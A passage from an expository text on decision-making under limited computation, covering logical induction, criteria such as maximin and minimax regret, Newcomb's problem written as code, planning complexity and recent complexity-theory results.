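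The philosopher Ian Hacking answered Savage in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) by weakening the test. Under his version, an agent is incoherent only if it accepts a set of bets that loses money in every case the agent has not ruled out. Someone who hasn't computed the digit has ruled out none of the ten values, so pricing each of the ten tickets at 10 cents is coherent. Pricing them at 12 cents each is incoherent, because the full set would cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1. Similarly, an agent must make B at least as probable as A only once it has established that A implies B.

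This excuses the bettor from computing the digit, and a programmer could implement it by keeping a list of the cases ruled out so far. But it is too permissive, because it also lets the bettor pay 91 cents for the ticket on 7 and a cent for each of the others, which adds up to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about all proposals that only relax the rule until a proof is found, since these don't specify what the probabilities should be in the meantime. The test also becomes easier to pass the less an agent reasons, because an agent that draws no conclusions rules out no cases.

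### Impossible worlds

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, kept expected utility but changed the set of worlds the agent averages over. In his example, an agent chooses between $100 and a box. The agent can read on a blackboard that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1 and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit isn't a 1, so the box contains $200.

In the standard theory, an option is a function that gives an outcome for each state of the world, and a state is a complete and consistent description of how things might be. The digit is the same in every consistent state, so the box pays $200 in all of them. The theory therefore treats the box as a sure $200 and predicts that everyone will take it. Representing the chooser's doubt requires an *impossible world*, a state in which the box is empty even though this is mathematically impossible. A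 chooser who gives that world a probability of one tenth values the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180.

Lipman saw three difficulties with adding every impossible world from the start. First, the agent in Savage's framework must rank every function from states to outcomes. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, there are at least 100,000 states, so a theory of limited reasoning would have the agent compare far more options than before. Second, some of the added worlds are very odd, such as one in which multiplication works normally except that 200 times 1 is not 200. Third, the agent must have sensible preferences after any news, including the news that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A.

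Lipman therefore started from the agent's choices and worked back to the worlds. If someone takes the $100, the model must include a world in which the box is empty. If that person cares only about expected dollars, the empty box must also have a probability of at least one half. The modeller adds only the impossible worlds that the observed preferences require, much as economists infer utilities from choices.

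This works well for an economist who can observe the agent's choices, but a programmer has none to observe until the program is written. Lipman's worlds describe what the agent works out without specifying how. He considered this an advantage because it avoids the regress of an agent that must reason about how much to reason.

His approach does show that a specification has to include the wording of the agent's information, because logically equivalent statements can lead the same person to different choices. Someone might choose differently after reading about the digit of √2 than after reading "the box contains $200". The standard theory treats these statements as identical information, but a program that has to parse the sentence and compute the digit does not.

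### A market in unproved sentences

Hacking restricted the cases in which a loss counts against the agent, while Garrabrant and colleagues restricted the bookmakers. In their theory, *logical induction*, an agent has to avoid only losses that a bookmaker with limited computing power could inflict on it indefinitely.

*Logical Induction* describes the agent's beliefs as prices in a stock market. For each sentence φ in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the agent posts a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, which is its probability for φ, and will buy or sell at that price. A slow theorem prover releases proved sentences over time. A *trader* is a strategy that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. Its holdings have a possible value on day n for each assignment of true and false to the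 sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic, with what the prover has released so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader whose strategy runs in time polynomial in n exploits the market.

If the agent keeps pricing the sentences "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents as n grows, a trader can sell a share in each, waiting for the prover to settle earlier bets before risking more. The trader must pay $1 on about one share in ten, so the profit averages 5 cents a share and the total grows without limit. An agent that satisfies the criterion must therefore bring its prices to about 10 cents, as long as no fast method predicts the digits. This justifies the price that seemed sensible at first and rules out 91 cents as a long-run price.

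Similar arguments yield the other guarantees:

- Every price settles down. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so that if A implies B, B ends up at least as probable as A.
- The limiting price of a sentence is $1 only if the sentence is provable, and zero only if its negation is.
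- The agent picks up patterns before it can prove the individual cases. If a program only ever gives outputs in a certain range, the agent learns to expect this of runs that it has had no time to carry out.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computable market satisfying the criterion exists for any theorem prover. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing.

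So Savage's request does not lead to paradox, at least in this form, but the answer is of limited use to someone who has to bet this afternoon. The guarantees hold in the limit, or as n grows, with poor bounds on how long they take. A market that satisfies the criterion still does so if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't constrain what the agent charges for a given ticket today. The algorithm is also very wasteful, and it doesn't choose what to think about, so it leaves out the cost of thinking that Savage wanted the theory to include. The researchers call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

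So far it has served mainly as a precise statement of what good reasoning under logical uncertainty would involve. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes when an agent would want such reasoning. A program that meets an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence about what the other will do before it has found a proof either way.

### What no program can compute

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no algorithm can entirely remove the wait for a language rich enough to express arithmetic. The paper starts from two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam placed on a theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be able to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

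If every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement. Only the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, must have probability 1, and if the axioms show that two sentences are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their probabilities.

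No program can do even this. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities to any accuracy. A second program could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, choosing whether to keep each sentence or its negation. At least one of the two always has a positive probability together with the sentences already kept, so the second program could compute both probabilities with increasing accuracy until one was definitely positive, and keep that one. The sentences kept would never contradict the axioms, because a contradiction has probability zero, and they would settle every question in arithmetic. The second program would thus produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

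The best available alternative is a program whose successive guesses approach the right probability. The agent cannot tell at any step how far off the guess is, or whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues regard such probabilities as no more useful than ones that cannot be defined at all. They point out that scientists also rely on results about the limit, as when they apply large-sample statistics to a finite sample, but in that case the theory gives the rate at which the error shrinks.

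Logical induction fits within these limits. A program can compute each day's prices, but they may break the laws of probability. The limiting prices obey those laws, so no program can compute them. No improved version could have a general, computable bound on its error, because such a bound would make the limiting prices computable.

The theorem does not apply to simpler languages. An agent whose beliefs concern 20 yes-or-no propositions can check them for consistency by going through 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, which a computer can do quickly, though a person would be slow. For richer languages, Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for an intermediate requirement, perhaps using impossible worlds. One option is to require only that an agent become certain of B once it has learned both A and "A implies B".

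### Writing it down

A program for Savage's bettor can be very short. It returns a price for the ticket on 7:

```
def price_of_seven(n, step_limit):
    digit = compute_pi_digit(n, step_limit)
    if digit is None:          # ran out of steps
        return 0.10
    if digit == 7:
        return 1.00
    return 0.00
```

The data are the position n and a method for computing π. The step limit sets how much inference the agent may do with them. With a high limit, the function behaves like a logically omniscient bettor for small n and like an ignorant one for large n. Using a slower method changes the n at which this switch happens. The prior of 0.10 represents the programmer's judgement that no digit is more common than another. If the programmer leaves out the case for running out of steps, the function reaches its last line and prices the ticket at zero, as if the bettor had computed the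 digit and found that it was not a 7.

What the agent can access also matters. This bettor has a method for computing the digit. If the digits came from a sealed device that the bettor could only watch, the step limit would have no effect, and observed frequencies would have to replace it. Similarly, the right program for Liu's investor depends on whether the investor has a likelihood table, the circuit's description or only a button that runs the circuit.

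The function keeps nothing between calls. It repeats its work if someone offers it the same ticket twice, and a thousand digits computed earlier would not change the 0.10. But the house seller who did not know whether the market was booming earned more by taking rejected offers into account. A specification therefore has to include what the agent stores as well as what it observes.

The sentence "the seller knows the distribution of offers" specifies only the seller's data. Two sellers who fit that description can still set different thresholds for the first buyer if one has finished the backward induction when the buyer arrives and the other has not.

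## Choosing the criterion and what it ranks

A seller who knows the distribution of offers and has finished the backward induction still has to choose a criterion. Maximizing the expected price and maximizing the chance of getting the highest offer require different thresholds, and learning more about the buyers would not settle which to maximize. The available information limits the choice, because a program without probabilities cannot compute expected utility. But a decision-maker with good probabilities may still prefer to maximize the worst-case outcome, and there are several criteria that don't require probabilities.

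### Four criteria for one table

Milnor's *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, compared criteria for choosing without probabilities. The version published in 1954 has a table of four options and four possible states of the world. The table below reproduces it with crops as the options and weather as the states. The payoffs are utilities.

| Option | Wet | Hot | Dry | Cold | Worst | Average | Hurwicz score | Largest regret |
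|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Rent the field out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Melons | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Maize | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

*Maximin*, the max-min rule from Simon's list, selects the option whose worst payoff is highest. Under this rule, the farmer rents the field out, because every other option pays nothing in its worst case.

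*Equal-probability averaging*, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats the states as equally likely and takes the highest average. The farmer sows wheat.

The *Hurwicz rule* scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains. With equal weights, the farmer plants melons, and switches only if the worst payoff gets more than three quarters of the weight. We can find a person's weights by asking what sure payoff they would consider as good as an option that pays either 0 or 1. A person who answers 3/8 puts 3/8 of the weight on the best payoff.

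*Minimax regret*, due to Savage, chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff in a given state and the highest payoff of any option in that state. The highest payoffs in the four columns are 2, 4, 1 and 1. Maize has a regret of 1 in every state, and every other option has a regret of at least 2 in some state, so the farmer sows maize.

As code, each criterion is a score to maximise:

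```
def maximin(row, table):
    return min(row)

def average(row, table):
    return sum(row) / len(row)

def hurwicz(row, table, w=0.5):
    return w * min(row) + (1 - w) * max(row)

def minus_regret(row, table):
    best = [max(column) for column in zip(*table)]
    return -max(b - x for b, x in zip(best, row))
```

Dillon and Heady (1960), in *Theories of Choice In Relation to Farmer Decisions*, used a table of the same pattern in a study of Iowa cattle feeders, with payoffs of up to 6,000. Each of the four criteria again picked a different row. Dillon and Heady saw no theoretical reason to prefer one criterion in advance and thought the choice depended on the farmer's psychology, judgement and circumstances.

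### Milnor's axioms

Milnor listed properties that a reasonable criterion should have, to find theoretical grounds for choosing one. In a review of *Decision Processes*, the book that contains the 1954 paper, Suppes (1955) reports that none of the four criteria has all the properties, and that Milnor characterised each criterion by a subset of them.

Under all four criteria, the ranking doesn't depend on the order of the rows and columns, an option with a higher payoff in every state ranks higher, and multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The criteria differ in four other properties.

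**Column duplication** requires that splitting a state into two states with identical payoffs not change the choice. Suppose the farmer divides hot years into those with an early spring and those with a late one, though the timing affects no crop. The average for wheat becomes 7/5 and the average for melons 8/5, so equal-probability averaging switches from wheat to melons.

**Bonus invariance** means that adding the same amount to every payoff in one column should not change the choice. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010) explains that a bonus or penalty from nature that arrives whatever you do is no reason to act differently. Suppose the government pays every farmer 5 in dry and cold years. Wheat then has the best worst payoff, 2, and the best Hurwicz score, 4, so both maximin and the Hurwicz rule switch to wheat.

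**Row adjunction** requires that a new option not change the choice among the old ones, though it may itself become the choice. Suppose the farmer also considers rice, which pays 4 in a wet year and nothing otherwise. The best payoff in a wet year rises from 2 to 4, so the largest regret for maize rises from 1 to 3, while for wheat it stays at 2. Minimax regret therefore switches from maize to wheat, even though it ranks rice joint last. This can happen because `minus_regret`, unlike the other functions in the code, uses `table`.

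**Convexity.** If two options are both best, tossing a coin to choose between them should be equally good. Under the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, rice and melons tie for best with a score of 2. A coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 2 in wet years, 2 in hot years and 0 in all others. It therefore scores only 1, even though the farmer will end up planting one of the two best crops.

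| Property | Maximin | Equal probabilities | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column duplication | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bonus invariance | no | yes | no | yes |
| Row adjunction | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Convexity | yes | yes | no | yes |

Row adjunction assumes that a new option gives no information about the state of the world. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders the salmon, hears that the kitchen also serves snails, and switches to steak. This is sensible if only good restaurants serve snails, because the new option then shows that the restaurant is good. The assumption may also fail for a program that finds its options by exploring.

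Anyone who accepts both row adjunction and bonus invariance, along with the shared properties, has to rank options by their average payoff, treating every state as equally probable. Melons (0, 4, 0, 0) and maize (1, 3, 0, 0) illustrate the argument. Since the states are interchangeable, we can sort each option's payoffs from lowest to highest, which gives (0, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 1, 3). Bonus invariance lets us subtract 3 from the last column, leaving (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Sorting again makes them identical, so the two crops must rank equally. The same steps work for any two options with the same average.

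By contrast, Hurwicz showed that column duplication, combined with symmetry, transitivity and a mild dominance condition, makes everything except the best and worst payoffs irrelevant. Take three states and the options (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Neither distinguishes the last two states, so we can merge them and get (4, 0) and (0, 4), which rank equally by symmetry. Any option with payoffs 0, m and 4, with m between 0 and 4, is at least as good as one of these and no better than the other, so it ranks equally too. With a hundred states, an option that pays 1 in ninety-nine of them and 0 in the other is no better than one that pays 1 in a single state and 0 in the rest. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* gives a simplified proof and calls the conclusion too restrictive, even though the axioms look plausible.

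Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that column duplication should be rejected. His argument uses three options with payoffs X = (2, 1, 1), Y = (1, 2, 2) and Z = (2, 2, 1). X and Y rank equally because column duplication lets us merge the second and third states, which leaves (2, 1) and (1, 2). Y and Z rank equally because they differ only in which state has the low payoff. So X and Z must also rank equally. But Z has a higher payoff than X in the second state and the same payoffs in the others, so Z should rank higher. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret avoid the contradiction only by treating X and Z as equally good.

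This defends equal-probability averaging against its best-known objection, but the programmer still has to decide which states to list. Gustafsson suggests separating two states only when some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably make the number of states explode. The TU Delft lecturer gives row adjunction a lot of weight and column duplication none, and so also favours averaging. This is a reasonable way to use Milnor's results, although the weights are the lecturer's own judgement.

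Single cases can be more persuasive than axioms. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines an offer about a discarded plastic bag in a park. You pay a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, and you receive a million pounds if it doesn't. Under maximin, you should decline the offer. Few people would agree, although most would also say they have some idea how likely the tetrahedron is.

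A programmer who can't choose one criterion might combine several by majority vote. For example, the options (2, 12, −3), (5, 5, −1) and (0, 10, −2) could be ranked by maximin, averaging and a Hurwicz rule with three quarters of the weight on the worst case, with one vote for each criterion. Two criteria rank the first option above the second, two rank the second above the third, and two rank the third above the first. A loop that keeps the winner of each comparison can therefore return any of the three options, depending on the order of the list.

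### Good enough as a criterion

Simon proposed a criterion that doesn't need a full ranking. Payoffs take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The chooser looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, and then for an option whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. In Milnor's table, a farmer who must be sure of a payoff of at least 1 can only rent the field out. If the farmer's standard is 0, every row is acceptable, and if it is 2, no row is.

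Dillon and Heady overlooked the last case. In their table, one option guarantees 500 and the others guarantee nothing, and they still recommended that option to a farmer whose standard is above 500. Simon's rule as he first stated it gives no answer there, so a program needs another instruction. Simon's suggestion was that the standard, which he called the *aspiration level*, falls when satisfactory options are hard to find and rises when they are easy to find. The falling half can be written like this:

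```
def satisfice(options, standard, step):
    while True:
        for option in options:
            if min(option) >= standard:
                return option
        standard = standard - step
```

If this program starts with a standard of 2 and lowers it by 0.5 at a time, it chooses to rent the field out, as maximin does. If it lowers the standard by 2 at a time, every row qualifies at once and the program returns wheat because wheat is listed first. Simon also allowed the chooser to keep the standard and search for more options, and he described choosers who rely more on searching as more persistent.

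Simon's method reduces computation by looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. He tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100. The method depends on the player being able to recognise enough of the winning positions.

Satisficing also works when payoffs are only partly ordered. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without having a rate of exchange between them, so sometimes neither of two jobs is better overall. Under Simon's rule, they set a minimum for each and accept any job that meets them all. He treated group decisions the same way, with a minimum for each member. However, exceeding one minimum can't make up for falling even slightly short of another, so a person who requires at least $40,000 and 20 days of leave will turn down $39,900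 with 60 days.

One objection to satisficing is that it passes over better options. Simon gave the example of a house seller who may find both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory but, if rational, would prefer $25,000. He answered that the seller may have to accept or reject the lower offer before the higher one arrives, and that a two-valued payoff may approximate the seller's real preferences well if money above a certain amount adds little. Neither answer applies to a seller who has both offers at once and wants the extra $9,000. Simon's own house seller takes the highest of each day's offers, and so maximises within each day and satisfices only from one day to the next.

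Simon argued that choosers generally don't know the cost of waiting for a better option. He accepted that if a seller could measure a better price and the cost of waiting for it in the same units, the seller could weigh one against the other and work out how long to hold out.

### How a criterion can change the cost of computing

The criterion makes the problem easier in chess, but a criterion can also make a problem much harder, even with the same options and information.

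In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms, sees an outcome and receives a reward. Normally each arm has a single unknown distribution of outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a version in which even the true hypothesis gives only a set of possible distributions for each arm, and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. An arm x is therefore worth its worst expected reward,

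v(x) = the minimum, over the distributions allowed for x, of the expected reward.

The learner's target for T rounds is T times the highest v(x). (The shortfall from this target is also called regret, but it is not the regret in Savage's rule.)

In Kosoy and Pathak's main case, each arm and each outcome is a point in a ball. An arm could be the settings of several dials, for example. The reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome, and linear equations connect the arm to the average outcomes that the adversary may produce. They found a polynomial-time learner whose total shortfall grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Their simpler algorithm had a rate of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved, working from their notes. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, a rate of T^(2/3) gives a shortfall of 10,000, and √T gives 1,000.

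Small changes of shape make the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in higher dimensions) instead of a ball, or if the arms form a polytope with many flat faces. It is then hard even for a learner who already knows the true hypothesis and only has to find the arm with the best worst case.

The problem is hard because v is a convex function of the dial settings, so it can have a separate peak at every corner of the polytope. Thirty dials that each run from 0 to 1 give a polytope with 60 faces but about a billion corners. An optimist with the same hypothesis, who ranks arms by their best case, can search for the arm and the outcome together. This means maximising a linear reward over a single convex set, which standard methods do efficiently. So when arms lie in a polytope and outcomes in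 a ball, finding the arm with the highest best-case reward is tractable, but finding the arm with the highest worst-case reward is not, unless P = NP.

Balls are an exception because each adds only one quadratic constraint. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the search for an arm as a maximisation with a small, fixed number of such constraints, which an existing method can solve in polynomial time.

### Ranking acts and ranking policies

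The criteria so far have ranked the rows of a table, but the programmer also decides what a row represents. It may be a single act, or a policy, which gives an action for every possible observation. It may also be a program, because two programs can carry out the same policy at different speeds, and that difference matters once the machine is fixed.

In the house sale, the seller makes the same choices whether she ranks acts or policies by expected price, because the thresholds from backward induction also form the best policy. The two rankings can lead to different choices when something in the environment responds to the policy itself.

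*Newcomb's problem* is the standard example. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take only box B ("one-box") or both boxes ("two-box"). A predictor has already put the million in box B if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Its predictions are practically always right. As code, the problem is a function that takes a policy and returns the money:

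```
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if prediction == "one-box" else 0
    choice = policy()
    if choice == "one-box":
        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

The agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so there are two simple policies to compare. `newcomb(one_box)` returns 1,000,000 and `newcomb(two_box)` returns 1,000. A program that ranks policies by this function's return value will one-box.

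The *twin prisoner's dilemma* has the same structure. Two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating.

```
def twins(policy):
    payoff = {("C", "C"): 10, ("C", "D"): -20,
              ("D", "C"): 20, ("D", "D"): -5}
    return payoff[policy(), policy()]
```

Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does, with 20 instead of 10 if the other copy cooperates and −5 instead of −20 if it defects. But both copies follow the same policy, so the function can only return 10 for a policy of cooperating or −5 for a policy of defecting, and the program that ranks policies cooperates.

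Both results follow without a special theory of prediction, because each function calls the policy twice and replacing the policy changes both calls. The predictor also doesn't have to be perfect. If it predicts either policy correctly with probability p, one-boxing earns p × 1,000,000 on average and two-boxing earns (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever p is above 50.05%.

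The code assumes that the policy can't tell the two calls apart. A program that counted its calls could one-box on the first and two-box on the second, and collect $1,001,000. To rule this out, the modeller has to run a fresh copy each time and give both copies the same inputs.

### A last-moment override

To rank acts instead, the modeller can let the final choice differ from the policy's output:

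```
def newcomb_override(policy, act):
    prediction = policy()
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if prediction == "one-box" else 0
    if act == "one-box":
        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

If we change the program to hold the policy fixed and compare the acts, two-boxing is better by 1,000 under either policy. When the policy is to one-box, one-boxing returns 1,000,000 and two-boxing returns 1,001,000. When the policy is to two-box, they return 0 and 1,000. The same change to the twins' code makes defecting better.

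Physically, an override would be something like a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the agent's hardware after the predictor has finished. If the agent had such an override and the predictor could not foresee it, two-boxing would clearly be right. One could therefore see the dispute as a disagreement about whether the environment contains overrides.

*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they would bring about, and its defenders have a good reply to this. They accept that agents follow their programming, and they use the override to work out what each act would lead to, given that the boxes are already full or empty and the agent can't change what is in them. They also agree that someone who installs a program before the predictor examines it should install `one_box`. In their view, this shows that the predictor rewards agents for being disposed to one-box, even though one-boxing is the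 worse act.

Both sides can accept what `newcomb` returns as an answer to the installer's question. They disagree about whether an agent standing in front of the boxes should ask that question or the one that `newcomb_override` answers. The code makes this disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it. Someone who ranks policies can point out that the best result in `newcomb_override`, $1,001,000, requires a policy of one-boxing and an act of two-boxing, so an agent whose act is its policy's output will never get it. The causal decision theorist can reply that an agent may be right to take the extra $1,000 even if it doesn't get the million.

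### Who put the link in?

One-boxing came out best because the line `prediction = policy()` was in the code, and the modeller put it there. Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, shows how much depends on this. Nesov's variant of the problem uses a separate program as the predictor. It always gives the same output as the agent's program but need not resemble it in any other way. In the notation used here, the first line becomes

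```
    prediction = predictor()
```

The predictions are as accurate as before. But when the loop over policies replaces `one_box` with `two_box`, this line and the contents of box B stay the same. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more, even though the program is ranking policies.

Nesov concludes that the agent should use the definitions of its own program and of the world to work out how the outcome depends on its decision, instead of being given this dependence in the problem statement. This requires the agent to find a proof that the two programs agree. The functions above skip this step, so they show what follows from a link between agent and predictor, but not how an agent could find one.

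The modeller can't work out which line to write from a predictor's track record. One predictor may be right 99% of the time because it runs a copy of the agent's program. Another may be right just as often because it looks up the agent's age and profession, which correlate with one-boxing or two-boxing. Changing the agent's policy would change the first predictor's forecast but not the second's. If the modeller writes `policy()` for the first and `predictor()` for the second, the same criterion will rank one-boxing higher in the first case and two-boxing higher in the second.

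## Choosing how the agent searches

A criterion can rank only the options that a program has found and evaluated. The search determines which options those are, so it affects the choice as well as how long it takes. Simon's chess method, for example, cut about 10²⁴ continuations to fewer than 100. At move 20, say, White picks a move that leads to a clearly won position if Black plays a certain way, and then tries Black's other replies. If a reply leads to another position that White recognises as won, White adds that position to the list of targets. If a reply lets Black escape, White drops the move and tries another.

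A program that does this needs four parts:

```
def search(position):
    for move in order(candidates(position)):
        if prune(position, move):
            continue
        if evaluate(position, move) == "won":
            return move
```

Here `candidates` generates the moves to consider, `order` arranges them, `prune` discards some without examining them, and `evaluate` assesses the rest. Changing any of the four can change which move the agent chooses.

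Two chess programs that both maximise material can choose different moves if they evaluate positions at different points. Chess players commonly count a queen as 9 points and a pawn as 1. A program that counts the pieces right after its own move will take a defended pawn with its queen, because it is then a pawn up. A program that also calculates the opponent's reply will find that this loses the queen, and will play something else. Simon imagined a game that pays the players after every ten moves according to the pieces they have left. A program that counted only the payment would capture a rook on the tenth move even if this allowed its opponent to checkmate it on the twelfth. He suggested adding to the payment an estimate of how good the position is after the tenth move, much as a firm values the machines it will still own at the end of a planning period.

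Pruning is safe if it removes only lines that can't affect the answer. Once White finds a reply that lets Black escape, for instance, it doesn't need to examine Black's other replies to the same move. But safe pruning alone leaves far more than 100 lines. Simon's 10²⁴ is about 32 legal moves per turn over 16 turns. To confirm that a plan wins, a program needs to examine only one White move per turn but every Black reply, which is still 32⁸, or about 10¹², lines. The rest of the saving must come from positions where Black has few legal replies, from stopping as soon as the result looks clear, or from ignoring replies that look hopeless. The last two can lead to mistakes. For example, a program that ignores every move that gives up the queen will never find a mate that begins with a queen sacrifice.

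The set of candidates can also change during the search. Simon's choosers widen the search when satisfactory options are scarce and narrow it when they are plentiful. A program that works this way may miss an excellent option because it found a few decent ones early.

### How hard planning is

In planning, the agent chooses a series of actions, and each action affects the situation the agent faces next. The standard model is a *Markov decision process*, which lists the states, the actions, and, for each action in each state, the reward and the probability of each next state.

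If the agent always sees the current state, planning is tractable. The program can use backward induction, as the house seller did, to find the best action for every state at each step. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds.

If the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state, such as a noisy sensor reading, the best action may depend on the whole history of signals. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in this case is *PSPACE-complete*, even if the number of steps is fixed in advance and no larger than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, so a polynomial-time planner for these problems would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every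 problem in NP.

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm always gives the right answer, even with unlimited time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999 for the question of whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. If later rewards count for less and less, a program can get within any chosen margin of the best value by planning for a long but finite period, because the rewards after that are negligible. But it still can't always tell whether the best value is above an exact threshold.

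Even the tractable case can take too long to solve, because the running time grows with the number of states. Designers usually describe a state by its properties, such as whether a door is open or a battery is low, and forty yes-or-no properties give about a trillion states.

### Preferences that a fast program can maximise

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which preferences a chooser can maximise in polynomial time. The chooser makes many decisions at once, such as buying one version of each of n investments, and maximises expected utility for some continuous utility function.

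The first result covers symmetric preferences, such as those of an investor who doesn't care which asset the income comes from. If P ≠ NP, such preferences are tractable only if the utility function is a sum with a separate term for each decision:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

The chooser can then make each decision without considering the others, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. This is a severe restriction, because if the investor cares only about total income, the formula holds only if they are indifferent to risk.

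Finding the best choice can be hard when an investor doesn't value every dollar equally. For example, a logical formula made up of clauses such as "x or not-y", each true if at least one of its entries is, can be turned into an investment problem. The problem has one equally likely scenario for each clause and one fund for each variable, and the investor chooses either the "true" or the "false" version of each fund. In the scenario for "x or not-y", the true version of fund x pays $1, and so does the false version of fund y. The investor needs $1 and has no use for more, so the utility is 1 if any chosen fund pays and 0 if none does. The expected utility is then the share of clauses that the chosen versions make true. An investor who could always find the best choice could therefore determine whether all the clauses can be true together, which is an NP-complete problem. An investor who valued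 every dollar equally would only have to pick, for each fund, the version that pays in more scenarios.

For preferences that are not symmetric, Camara describes a looser condition called *Hadwiger separability*, which allows some decisions to depend on each other but limits how many. For example, someone might be choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. Both purchases depend on the location, but not on each other once the location is fixed. For each location, the person can decide on each purchase separately, and then compare locations.

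A chooser whose preferences don't meet the condition could settle for an approximation. In the example with the funds, tossing a coin for each fund gives the investor at least half of the best expected utility, because in every scenario at least one fund pays in one of its versions. But Camara proved that, for many objectives, no tractable rule can both guarantee a positive fraction of the best payoff and maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems stay intractable even for programs that get a precomputed hint for each input size. A chooser who uses a good approximation will therefore look irrational to an economist who tests the choices against the expected-utility axioms.

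These results concern what choosers could do. Camara (2023) treats what people actually do when they face an intractable problem as a separate question, on which economists have not reached a consensus.

### What the hardness results assume

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a program may still solve the instances that someone cares about, as one did for the tour of Sweden.

Most hardness results also depend on conjectures, and several of these failed in October 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hypotheses about running times. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places, which takes about n³ steps. Many researchers had relied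 on the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower these exponents to argue that other problems were hard too. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first improvement would save about 1% of the steps, all else being equal.

Earlier researchers had shown how to convert both problems into a question about triangles in networks, and had taken this as evidence that the triangle question was hard. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then found a fast algorithm for a version of the triangle question, and their conversions turned it into faster algorithms for the original problems.

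Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, according to which the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, had doubted the hypothesis publicly for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. The new algorithms take time

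2^O(n log log n / √log n),

which grows more slowly than any exponential in n, but only just. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) improves one of them. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, its bound beats the best earlier algorithm only above about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than anyone could write down.

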